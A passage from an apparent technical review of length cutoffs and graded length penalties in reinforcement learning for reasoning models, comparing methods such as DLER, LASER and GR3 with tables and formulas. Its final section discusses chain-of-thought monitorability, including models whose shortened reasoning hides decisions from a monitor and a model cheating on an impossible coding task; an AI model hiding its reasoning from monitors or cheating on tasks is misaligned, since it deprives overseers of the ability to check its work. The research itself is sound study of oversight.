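| R1-Distill model | Original | 4,000-token cutoff | 8,000-token cutoff |
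|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 43.1%, 3,342 tokens | 52.2%, 5,151 tokens |
| 7B | 55.1%, 13,088 tokens | 54.8%, 2,958 tokens | 62.6%, 4,903 tokens |
| 32B | 72.4%, 10,299 tokens | 65.3%, 2,622 tokens | 73.2%, 4,151 tokens |

The higher cutoff added 8 or 9 points on AIME at every model size, but less than 1 point on the easier MATH500 problems. With only thirty AIME questions, any single gap is uncertain, but similar gaps in three models are decent evidence that 4,000 tokens is too tight for hard mathematics, even when the average answer ends up well below 4,000. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 7 points under the tighter cutoff, much as QwQ-32B lost accuracy under ThinkPrune.

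Most of the shortening came from the 8,000-token cutoff and the rest of the recipe, not the adaptive rule. Without the rule, the smallest model averaged 6,879 tokens on the AIME, down from 15,498, which is about five-sixths of the total reduction, and scored 51.5%. Adding the rule cut length by another 25% on the AIME and 35% on AMC problems, and changed accuracy by less than a point either way. Removing the rule's condition that every rollout must be correct lowered the AIME score to 47.8% and barely changed the length, so exempting harder questions from the rule seems to matter.

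### How to tell whether the limit is wrong

The truncation ratio is the obvious number to watch, and the right value depends on the run's purpose and stage. In a run meant to shorten answers, the ratio is expected to start high and should then fall. In a run meant to build up reasoning, a ratio that stays high after the reward has levelled off is a reason to raise the limit, as it was at the end of the 8,000-token stage above.

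Silent groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward, should be separated into those that are entirely correct and those that are entirely wrong. If many are entirely correct, the questions are too easy, and harder ones will probably help more than a new limit. If many are entirely wrong, either the questions are too hard or the limit is cutting off answers that would have been right. Letting truncated rollouts continue, as in the earlier test, will show which is the cause.

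It also helps to record the lengths of correct and wrong outputs separately. With one batch generated under a generous limit, a developer can estimate the success rate under any lower one before training starts:

success rate at L = share of rollouts that are correct and have at most L tokens

For the earlier group of eight, the rate is 50% at 10,000 tokens, 25% at 4,000 and zero at 1,000. These rates apply only at the start of the run, because the lengths change as the model learns.

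Average length is hard to interpret on its own. In the 3,072-token runs of *PAEC*, outputs got shorter at first under every method, then slightly longer again under the methods that kept the model's choices varied. Yang and colleagues treat length as a clue to the model's behaviour, not as a measure of its reasoning.

Tests also need a generous token limit, because otherwise scores partly measure whether the model finishes its answer. Verma's model looked broken on grade-school mathematics because its chain of thought used up the 512-token limit before it reached the boxed answer, and the verifier then took a number from the working instead. With a 2,048-token limit, the chain of thought switched off and a stricter verifier, the model scored 90.5%. The untrained model scored 89.5% on the same test, a difference of two questions in 200, so training had barely changed the score.

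*GlyphBench* shows how large the finishing effect can be. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 text-based games with a limit of 4,096 tokens per turn, then tested it on 3,100 reasoning problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 56.04% to 63.48%. The share of outputs that hit the test limit fell from 22.55% to 6.54%, and the average length fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700.

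The original model finished 77.45% of its outputs, and the trained model finished 93.46%. If truncated outputs are never correct, 72.4% of the original model's finished outputs were right, compared with 67.9% of the trained model's. On these figures, the entire gain in overall accuracy comes from finishing more often, and accuracy among finished outputs fell, as it did early in the Skywork run. The calculation is rough because the verifier accepted some truncated outputs that had a readable answer. It also can't rule out better reasoning, which may itself make a model finish sooner. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that the length figures don't identify the cause.

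If the trained model gains only by finishing more often, its lead over the original model should shrink as the token limit rises. The lead was 9.2 points at 8,000 tokens, 8.4 at 16,000 and 7.4 at 32,000, but the original model still overran the 32,000-token limit on more than a fifth of its attempts. On competition mathematics, with 65,500 tokens allowed, the two models scored 78.6% and 78.4%. Such close scores would fit with training having mainly taught the model to finish, but they could also mean that skills learned from games transfer less well to mathematics.

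## Is a plain cutoff better than a graded length penalty?

Neither a cutoff nor a graded penalty is better in every case. With ordinary GRPO, the best graded rewards give higher accuracy than a cutoff at about the same output length. With DLER's improved recipe, that advantage seems to disappear, and the cutoff needs less computing power. Cutoffs lose accuracy mostly on hard questions, while some graded penalties lose it mostly on easy ones.

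### Five rewards in one formula

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, write most length rewards in a common form:

reward = C + λ × S

C depends on correctness, S depends on length, and λ controls when S applies. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let |o| be the output's length in tokens. Five designs then look like this:

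- Cutoff: C = 0 and λ = 1. S equals R if |o| ≤ L, and 0 otherwise.
- Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI: C = R and λ = 1. S = 0.5 − (|o| − shortest)/(longest − shortest), using the shortest and longest outputs in the group. For wrong answers, S can't rise above 0.
- Arora and Zanette's penalty: C = R, and S = −α × sigmoid((|o| − mean)/standard deviation). It applies only to correct answers and uses the mean and standard deviation of their lengths. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
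- L1, which gives the model a target length T for each question: C = R and λ = 1. S = −α × (distance of |o| from T), for right and wrong answers alike.
- LASER, Liu, Zhou and colleagues' own method: C = R, and a correct answer of at most T tokens gets a bonus of α.

Suppose a group contains correct answers of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens and a wrong answer of 3,000. Set L and T to 4,000, and α to 0.2 for Arora and Zanette's penalty, 0.0003 for L1 and 0.5 for LASER. The correct answers then get these rewards:

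| Design | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | GRPO advantage at 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Arora and Zanette | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.44 |
| L1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.94 |
| LASER | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The wrong answer gets −0.3 under L1 and 0 under the others. The Kimi reward and Arora and Zanette's penalty favour the shortest correct answer. The cutoff and LASER each give the 1,000-token and 3,000-token answers the same reward, but LASER still gives the 5,000-token answer 1 point more than the wrong one. L1 gives the shortest answer almost nothing because its length is far from the target.

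### What a graded penalty adds

A graded penalty can teach a model to produce a 1,000-token solution instead of a 3,000-token one, which a 4,000-token cutoff can't do directly. But the developer then has to decide how large the penalty per token should be relative to the reward for a correct answer. The L1 setting above subtracts a full point for missing the target by 3,333 tokens. With a 4,000-token target, a correct answer of 500 tokens scores −0.05, while a wrong answer of exactly 4,000 tokens scores 0.

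The Kimi reward can favour shorter answers even when all of them are wrong. Three wrong answers of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens in a group score 0, 0 and −0.5. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, so the update makes the two shorter wrong answers more likely. With a cutoff, all three score 0 and the group has no effect. Training collapsed when Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried the Kimi reward in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They attribute this to the reward adding a length term even when the answer is wrong.

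Limiting the penalty to correct answers avoids this problem, but changing its weight may still have little effect. Without the wrong answer in the example group, Arora and Zanette's penalty gives the three correct answers GRPO advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22 for any positive α, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the weight. Li, Lou and colleagues say that under their own reward, too, the longer answers get negative advantages when every answer is correct, however small the penalty is.

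This may explain an odd result in Liu, Zhou and colleagues' experiments with Arora and Zanette's penalty. With weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the trained models averaged 2,798, 3,402, 3,085 and 2,629 tokens. Average length changed little across this eightfold range of weights, and it didn't rise or fall steadily. Arora and Zanette's own algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the weight should matter more there.

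### Losses on hard questions and on easy ones

Two teams compared a cutoff with Arora and Zanette's penalty, both starting from R1-Distill-1.5B. Each cell gives accuracy and average output length.

| Study | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | None | 28.9%, 15,956 | 83.9%, 5,042 |
| | Cutoff of 8,192 | 24.8%, 4,465 | 81.8%, 1,795 |
| | Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 28.1%, 5,628 | 78.1%, 1,135 |
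| | LASER, target of 2,048 | 29.2%, 4,815 | 83.6%, 1,913 |
| Li, Lou and colleagues | GRPO without length control | 41.0%, 12,885 | 87.2%, 5,788 |
| | Cutoff of 8,000 | 34.8%, 6,684 | 87.6%, 2,918 |
| | Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 | 60.5%, 1,265 |

In both studies, the cutoff lost more accuracy on the hard AIME questions, while Arora and Zanette's penalty lost more on the easier MATH500. Response length explains the cutoff's weakness on AIME. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that over 75% of AIME responses exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% of MATH500 responses.

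Li, Lou and colleagues attribute the loss on easy questions to how the other penalty measures length. It divides by the standard deviation of the lengths, which is small when a model's answers to an easy question are all about as long as each other. Correct answers of 990, 1,000 and 1,010 tokens get the same rewards as those of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000, so ten extra tokens lower the reward as much in the first group as 2,000 do in the second. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, one model trained this way wrote a single line of faulty working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

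Across four benchmarks, LASER averaged 57.1% with 2,895 tokens, compared with 55.3% and 2,915 tokens for the 8,192-token cutoff. The comparison is useful because the lengths are almost equal. Liu, Zhou and colleagues say LASER did better because it does not treat long correct answers as failures.

A version called LASER-D sets separate length targets for easy, medium and hard questions. It periodically samples answers to a small set of training questions and picks the shortest target expected to fit at least one correct answer. For hard questions, it assumes that only one answer in eight is correct, so the target must be long enough to fit all eight. That target therefore stays near the overall limit of 16,384 tokens and does little to shorten those answers. LASER-D averaged 60.3% accuracy with 3,520 tokens, while a 10,240-token cutoff gave 56.7% with 3,489.

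The cutoff may have been at a disadvantage in these runs. In the main text, Liu, Zhou and colleagues say they counted overlong answers as incorrect and scored incorrect answers −0.5, but an appendix lists a score of 0 for overlong answers. If the appendix is right, an overlong answer scored better than a wrong one, which would have weakened the incentive to finish within the limit.

### Several penalties under one recipe

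Liu, Dong and colleagues tested whether the choice of penalty still matters once the training algorithm works well. They trained R1-Distill-7B with the full DLER recipe and a 4,000-token target, using a cutoff, a cosine-shaped penalty, LASER's bonus and L1-Max in separate runs. L1-Max is a version of L1 meant to penalise only answers that exceed the target.

No penalty gave answers that were both shorter and more accurate than the others, and each produced a different balance of length and accuracy. The researchers describe this as moving along the accuracy-length frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. A model trained with the LASER reward and the DLER recipe was more accurate than the published LASER-D model and a close variant, with similar or shorter answers. The same kind of reward gave better results with a different algorithm.

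This is good evidence that the algorithm matters, but weaker evidence that the penalties are equivalent, because the test covered one model and one target length on three benchmarks, one of which, AIME, is small.

Results for the cutoff alone also suggest that training details matter a lot. Three teams trained R1-Distill-1.5B with a cutoff of about 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model scored between 28.9% and 30.0% on AIME 2024 in all three teams' tests. After training, it scored 19.2% for Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 32.5% for Li, Lou and colleagues, and 34.4% for Liu, Dong and colleagues. This 15-point range is much wider than the gap of about 4 points between the cutoff and LASER at similar lengths.

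DLER's fixes probably can't explain most of the range of results, because Li, Lou and colleagues came within two points of DLER using a fairly standard version of GRPO. The two better runs seem to have used 16 rollouts per question at a temperature of 1. The weakest used eight at 0.6, which gives the model fewer and less varied attempts to learn from. No team tested these settings separately, so the idea that they matter is a guess.

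The cutoff's clearest advantage is that it takes less compute. Software can stop a rollout as soon as it reaches the limit, while LASER and L1-Max need the whole output. A batch of 512 questions with 16 rollouts each contains at most 33 million tokens under a 4,000-token cutoff, compared with up to 134 million under the 16,384-token limit used for LASER.

### A relative reward that shortened outputs more

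The weakest result for a cutoff comes from Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, who found, as described earlier, that tight limits barely shortened outputs. They also tried a relative length reward, which applies only to questions the model gets right at least 75% of the time. It gives correct answers up to one extra point for being shorter than the group's average and takes away up to half a point for being longer. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the text makes the intention clear.)

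Adding the relative length reward to the 8,192-token limit made outputs 25.8% shorter, compared with 5.6% for the limit alone, and accuracy stayed close to the original. Part of the advantage probably comes from problems that the model always answers correctly. When the model attempted each training problem eight times, only 46.9% of problems produced both right and wrong answers. With the relative length reward, the model can also learn from problems where all eight answers are right.

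The cutoff's small effect may partly reflect how the team chose which version of the model to report. Of the versions that lost no more than one point of accuracy on 200 validation problems, they chose the one with the shortest answers. Hou and colleagues started from the same model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, but allowed a larger loss of accuracy, and their cutoffs shortened its answers by 43%. They also used different questions and stated the length limit in the prompt, which may also have contributed to the larger reduction.

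The relative reward, combined with the 4,096-token limit, shortened MATH500 answers by 39.6% but also lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 83.6%. On the AIME, answers shrank by only 11.1% and accuracy hardly changed. As with Arora and Zanette's penalty, most of the shortening and most of the loss in accuracy occurred on easier questions.

### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Li, Lou and colleagues propose a method called Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR3, which multiplies the reward instead of adding a length term:

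reward = R / (1 + α × |o| / mean length of the group)

With α = 0.33, the correct answers of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens in the first example get rewards of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.65. The wrong answer gets 0 at any length. The 5,000-token answer keeps a small advantage of +0.21.

For pass/fail rewards, multiplying the reward by a length factor is equivalent to adding a penalty that applies only to correct answers, as the researchers acknowledge. GR3's advantage over Arora and Zanette's penalty must therefore come from other choices, such as dividing by the average length instead of the standard deviation. In a group averaging 1,000 tokens, correct answers of 990 and 1,010 tokens get nearly equal rewards, 0.754 and 0.750. GRPO would magnify even that small difference if every answer in the group were correct, so the researchers filter out such groups.

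GR3 uses the largest α that nearly always leaves a correct answer of average length with a non-negative advantage. After 800 training steps, R1-Distill-1.5B trained with GR3 scored 44.0% on AIME 2024 with 8,760 tokens. The 8,000-token cutoff gave 34.8% with 6,684 tokens, and GRPO without length control gave 41.0% with 12,885. GR3 also had the highest MATH500 score, 88.7%, with fewer tokens than the cutoff.

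The strongest result against a plain cutoff is GR3's nine-point lead on the AIME after equal training. But the GR3 model used 31% more tokens there, and the cutoff runs didn't include DLER's repairs. The GR3 team also tested the published DLER models, without retraining them under its own conditions. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter DLER model scored 49.5% with 3,272 tokens, and GR3 scored 60.1% with 7,923. This suggests that longer answers are worth having on hard questions, but it doesn't show which method would score higher if both used the same number of tokens.

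GR3 also works with rewards that are not pass/fail. When Li, Lou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on scores from a learned reward model, plain GRPO doubled the model's average answer length on one benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. GR3 kept the average at 1,178 tokens and scored slightly higher.

### How much length is useful

A length penalty can improve accuracy if a model would otherwise write too much. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared three graded methods on R1-Distill-1.5B: Arora and Zanette's penalty, one that penalizes each token more on questions the model solves more often, and one that gives shorter correct answers more weight in the update. They varied the strength of each method and kept the rest of the training setup largely the same.

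With all three methods, accuracy rose with average output length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The same pattern appeared in programming tests and in several tests of two other models. On AIME 2024, a 4-billion-parameter base model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens under the best penalty and 19.5% with over 12,000 tokens without one. The similarity between the methods supports Liu, Dong and colleagues' view that the choice of penalty matters less than the average output length it produces.

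On the harder AIME 2025, however, accuracy kept rising with length for two of the three models, so the best length depends on the questions. It also depends on how people use the answers. Nohara and colleagues found that the most common answer across many attempts was right more often as outputs got longer, even after single attempts had stopped getting more accurate. A developer who samples many answers and takes the most common one may therefore want longer outputs than one who samples a single answer.

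Every run had a 16,000-token cap that fewer than 10% of rollouts exceeded at the start of training, so the study doesn't show where a tight cutoff would fall on these curves.

A graded penalty can also remove reasoning that a task needs. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long documents. They tested it on CL-bench, which counts an answer as correct only if it meets every item on a checklist. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 22.8% to 24.6% and its median chain of thought from 7,626 tokens to 10,481. They repeated the training with a penalty that started at 8,000 tokens and grew until the reward reached 0 at 16,000. With the penalty, the median was 4,012 tokens and the score was 20.9%.

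The benchmark has 1,899 tasks, so the loss of 3.7 points is probably not just chance in which tasks were chosen. The drop below the starting score is less certain. The median length also ended up at half the length where the penalty began, so a penalty that applies only to longer answers can still push lengths well below its threshold, as a cutoff can.

This result is weak evidence about which design is better, because Wu, Xiao and colleagues didn't test a plain cutoff. Their training reward was the share of checklist items that an answer met, as judged by another model. A longer answer can score higher under this reward by covering more items, whereas a mathematics answer gets nothing extra once it is correct. A cutoff at 8,000 tokens might have done just as much harm.

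### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

These studies may disagree for several reasons. The training algorithm could account for LASER's lead over the cutoff, which appeared under GRPO but not under DLER. The starting model matters for Mu and colleagues' result, because DeepScaleR had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The task matters for CL-bench. The test set-up also makes a difference. Li, Lou and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter DLER model at 49.5% on AIME 2024, while its developers reported 55.6%. The original model also scored 3 points lower in their tests, but that accounts for only about half the gap.

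A fair test would compare the two penalties using the same starting model, questions, algorithm, number of rollouts and rule for choosing which version of the model to report. It would try several settings of each penalty, so that models could be compared at equal output lengths, and report results on easy and hard questions separately. Repeating each run would show how much the results vary by chance. Nohara and colleagues' design is the closest to this. Its main gap could be filled by adding a series of cutoffs from about 2,000 to 10,000 tokens.

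The test would also have to compare the methods both after equal numbers of training steps and after equal computing time. Steps take less computing time with the cutoff, so in equal time it would allow more of them, which might recover some of the accuracy it loses.

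## What disappears from the reasoning, and can people still follow it?

Training with a length cutoff mainly removes second thoughts, such as hesitation, repeated checks and alternative approaches. Researchers have counted the words and steps that disappear, but they have hardly tested whether a reader can still follow the remaining reasoning or spot a mistake in it.

### Which words and steps go

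Hou and colleagues counted certain phrases per 1,000 tokens in R1-Distill-1.5B's answers to MATH500, before and after ThinkPrune training. Phrases that signal hesitation or self-correction became much rarer, those that signal checking became slightly rarer, and those that signal core computation became slightly more common.

These rates don't reflect how much shorter the answers became. Over all three stages of training, the average MATH500 answer shrank from 5,560 tokens to 1,938, so a phrase that kept the same rate would appear about 65% less often in each answer. The model writes much less computation, even though computation makes up a larger share of each answer. Some of the missing computation was surely repetition, but the rates don't show how much.

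The team also had GPT-4o divide each solution into phases and counted the steps in each. A smaller share of steps went to reassessing the solution, exploring alternatives and presenting the answer, and a larger share to applying known results and simplifying expressions. In one example with a budget of 2,000 thinking tokens, the original model spent 453 tokens understanding the problem, ran out of tokens before finding its mistake, and answered wrongly. The trained model spent 166 tokens on that phase and answered correctly.

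Liu, Dong and colleagues made a similar count for R1-Distill-7B on the 2024 AIME, before and after DLER training. A step here is a block of text between blank lines. The keywords include "wait", "but", "however", "alternatively" and "hmm".

| Answers | Steps before | Steps after | Keywords before | Keywords after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 461 | 118 | 207 | 51 |
| Correct | 245 | 108 | 85 | 28 |
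| Wrong | 736 | 131 | 361 | 81 |

Wrong answers shrank the most, which the researchers take as a sign that the model overthinks less. The keywords disappeared at about the same rate as the text around them, going from 45 per 100 steps before training to 43 after. They fell from 35 to 26 per 100 steps in correct answers but rose from 49 to 62 in wrong ones. This differs from the ThinkPrune result, perhaps because AIME problems are harder or because DLER's higher clipping limit protects these words.

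The table also suggests that training makes wrong answers harder for readers to spot. Before training, a wrong answer had three times as many steps as a correct one, so extreme length was a useful warning. Afterwards, it had only 1.2 times as many. Keywords still help to tell the two apart, since wrong answers contain 2.9 times as many as correct ones, down from 4.2 times.

### Entropy and exploration

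Liu, Dong and colleagues also measured how undecided the model is at each token. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy H is about 0.06 when one token has 99% of the probability and another has 1%, and 1.61 when five tokens are equally likely. Most tokens in a chain of thought have low entropy, and the few with high entropy tend to be words that start a new step or change the direction of the reasoning.

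The team compared the original model, the DLER model and a published model trained with a variant of LASER. The LASER model had fewer high-entropy tokens than the original, while the DLER model had slightly more. They conclude that DLER better preserves the model's ability to explore. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) argues that shortening the reasoning lowers entropy while exploration raises it, and recommends training for each in a separate stage. DLER's result suggests that one stage can be enough if the algorithm protects rare tokens.

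High entropy means that the model could continue in several ways, but those ways may not lead to different methods. The DLER model solved fewer distinct AIME questions in 16 attempts than the original, which suggests that exploration was not fully preserved. Its answers are also about a quarter as long. If the share of high-entropy tokens rose from 10% of 13,241 tokens to 12% of 3,230, for example, the number per answer would still fall from about 1,320 to 390.

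### Does training penalise the word "wait" itself?

The word "wait" could disappear because the model does better without it, or because it appears in long answers, which fail because of the cutoff. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that almost never wrote "wait" and fine-tuned it on correct solutions containing sentences that began with the word. Then they trained it with GRPO for 400 steps.

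| Fine-tuning examples | Limit (tokens) | Outputs over the limit before GRPO (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3,072 | 48.4 | 7.52 → 0 |
| 64 | 3,072 | 18.5 | 1.60 → under 0.001 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 23.3 | 7.45 → under 0.01 |

In the first run, the word disappeared, with no occurrences in a sample of about 3 million tokens, while accuracy on MATH500 rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. But nearly half the outputs had been exceeding the length limit and receiving no reward, so the cutoff could have been the cause.

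The run with the 8,192-token limit was the control for length. Its figures in the last column cover only outputs that finished. Before the run, the researchers fixed how they would read the ratio

A = rate of "wait" after GRPO / rate before GRPO

A value of 0.5 or more would mean that length explained the loss, and a value below 0.2 would mean that training penalised the word itself. The result was 0.0003 (95% interval 0.0001 to 0.0006), so Kou and colleagues conclude that length did not cause the loss.

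The control shows that the word can disappear without a tight limit, but it doesn't fully rule out length as a cause. Almost a quarter of outputs still exceeded the limit at the start of training, and if those contained "wait" more often, GRPO would have made the word less likely even in outputs that finish. GRPO's division by length also favours short correct answers under any limit. A parallel run under the 3,072-token limit seeded the neutral word "Next" instead, and training removed 88% of that too. Much of the loss may therefore come from GRPO removing a recently taught habit, with an additional effect specific to "wait".

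The word "wait" doesn't disappear in every run. The OLMo-3 family of open models picked it up from training data before reinforcement learning, and one published reinforcement learning recipe then raised its rate from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. In 17 of 18 training runs on base models that lacked the word, it remained almost absent, yet accuracy across all 18 runs rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. A model can improve a great deal without writing "wait", so the drops in the ThinkPrune and DLER counts don't by themselves show that the models check less.

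A more direct test is to plant an error and see whether the model reacts. Kou and colleagues gave models the start of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic mistake, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning with the OLMo-3 recipe, "wait" followed a planted mistake 73.7% of the time, up from 47.1%, and followed correct working 25.4% of the time, up from 19.9%. Running this test before and after training with a tight cutoff would help show whether a model that writes "wait" less often also misses more of its own errors.

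Their study is also a reason for caution about GPT-4o's labels in the ThinkPrune analysis. In a blind check of 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 run, one language model's labels showed revisions falling from 26.0% of sentences to 12.9%, while human experts' labels showed a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%. A second model's labels also showed a rise.

### Shorter text and missing steps

An AIME answer of 3,000 tokens is easier to read than one of 13,000 if the extra 10,000 are false starts and repeated checks. But the reward depends only on the final answer and the length, so a model can also save tokens by leaving out steps that a reader needs. For 17 × 24, writing "= 408" gets the same reward as showing 340 + 68. Skipping steps gains nothing when the full working already fits under the cutoff, so the pressure to skip them should be strongest on problems where it would barely fit. Those are often the hard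 problems, where readers most need the working. This prediction follows from how the reward is defined, but nobody seems to have tested it.

Hou and colleagues' only measure of readability is perplexity, which is how hard a text is for another language model to predict. A perplexity of 2 means that the other model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity hardly changed for R1-Distill-1.5B (1.91 to 1.90), rose slightly for DeepScaleR-1.5B (1.95 to 2.02) and fell for QwQ-32B (2.37 to 2.24). This is decent evidence that the models did not start producing gibberish or mixing languages. It is little evidence about missing steps, because a few unexpected jumps barely change an average over thousands of tokens, and text that repeats endlessly would have very low perplexity.

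*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two better-suited measures, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning at all. Both differ from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. For example, a short proof can be legible and still omit the hint that the model copied its answer from.

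### What happens when training favours short reasoning

The nearest thing to a test of a cutoff comes from Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B and a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, rewarding only accuracy and format, and then slipped hints into test questions. Another language model, the monitor, read the chain of thought and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score is one that Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI adapted in *Monitoring Monitorability*:

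score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and correctly clears 95% of the others scores 0.76, while random guessing scores 0.25.

In runs on mathematics with different maximum lengths, the longer limit seemed to reduce gains in this score, even when it improved performance. This goes against the worry that a tighter limit makes reasoning harder to monitor. But the comparison is relevant to truncation rewards only if the shorter limit cut off a sizeable share of rollouts. Xiong and colleagues also attribute the gains mainly to less varied outputs and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the written reasoning.

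The other training evidence comes from graded penalties. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a LessWrong post by Luc Feron and a co-author, describes training two small models with a penalty like Arora and Zanette's. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a professor's opinion. When a model switched to the hinted option, they counted its reasoning as faithful if it gave the hint as a reason. Faithfulness rose as the penalty got stronger. About 59% of the increase remained after they adjusted for the change in length, so shorter answers explain only part of it.

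Arora and Zanette had reported a fall in faithfulness. They searched for words such as "professor", so a model that mentioned the hint and then claimed to ignore it would have counted as faithful. Feron and a co-author largely reproduced the earlier figures with that method. When they applied their own method to the same models, they found a rise. Their definition of faithfulness seems closer to what a monitor needs, but the result is fragile because it depends so strongly on the definition. The rates also changed considerably with the position of the hint in the question.

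The same models took more shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text, the original 4-billion-parameter model usually went through it word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of the failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. A reader could see this shortcut in the chain of thought. In a programming task, however, the most compressed model often left out existing code that it should have copied, and a language model reading its reasoning could not detect the decision to leave it out. The model did include such code when something in it needed changing.

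A shorter chain of thought can also keep its padding. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe that reads the model's internal activity to measure "performative" reasoning, which is text written after the model has effectively settled on an answer. A penalty of 0.25 points per 10,000 characters gave the shortest reasoning on programming problems but raised the performative score from 0.267 to 0.374. When a separate judge compared outputs side by side for padding relative to length, the penalised model showed no advantage over the baseline. The penalty did not remove padding in particular on either measure, so the model must also have cut working that came before it settled on an answer.

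Shortening can affect behaviour beyond the reasoning text. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several compression methods and found frequent losses in safety, resistance to hallucination and performance across languages. The losses varied a lot between methods, so they don't indicate how large the effect of a cutoff would be.

### Comparing long and short reasoning

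Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitoring generally worked better when a model had reasoned for longer, but they ran models at different effort settings rather than training them under different length limits. They used 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some checked whether a monitor could detect the influence of a hint, others whether it could identify the theorem behind a correct answer or notice that a model had cheated on an impossible coding task. Monitoring was often unreliable when the monitor saw only short chains of thought or only the model's actions.

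A model on a low effort setting may do less reasoning, while one trained with a cutoff may do the same reasoning in fewer words, so the effort results are only weak evidence about the effect of a cutoff. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists limits on time or tokens among the reasons reinforcement learning might harm monitoring, because they encourage models to reason less. In two of the company's large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Those runs show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to harm monitorability, but they didn't isolate the effect of a length limit.

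One remedy is to ask the model follow-up questions, which doesn't require longer reasoning on every question. Guan and colleagues asked models, for example, whether they had used a hint, and also gave the monitor the new chain of thought. This helped most at low effort settings. The follow-up answers alone helped less than the reasoning behind them, so a developer who tries this with a model trained to be brief would need to leave it room to reason about the follow-up question.
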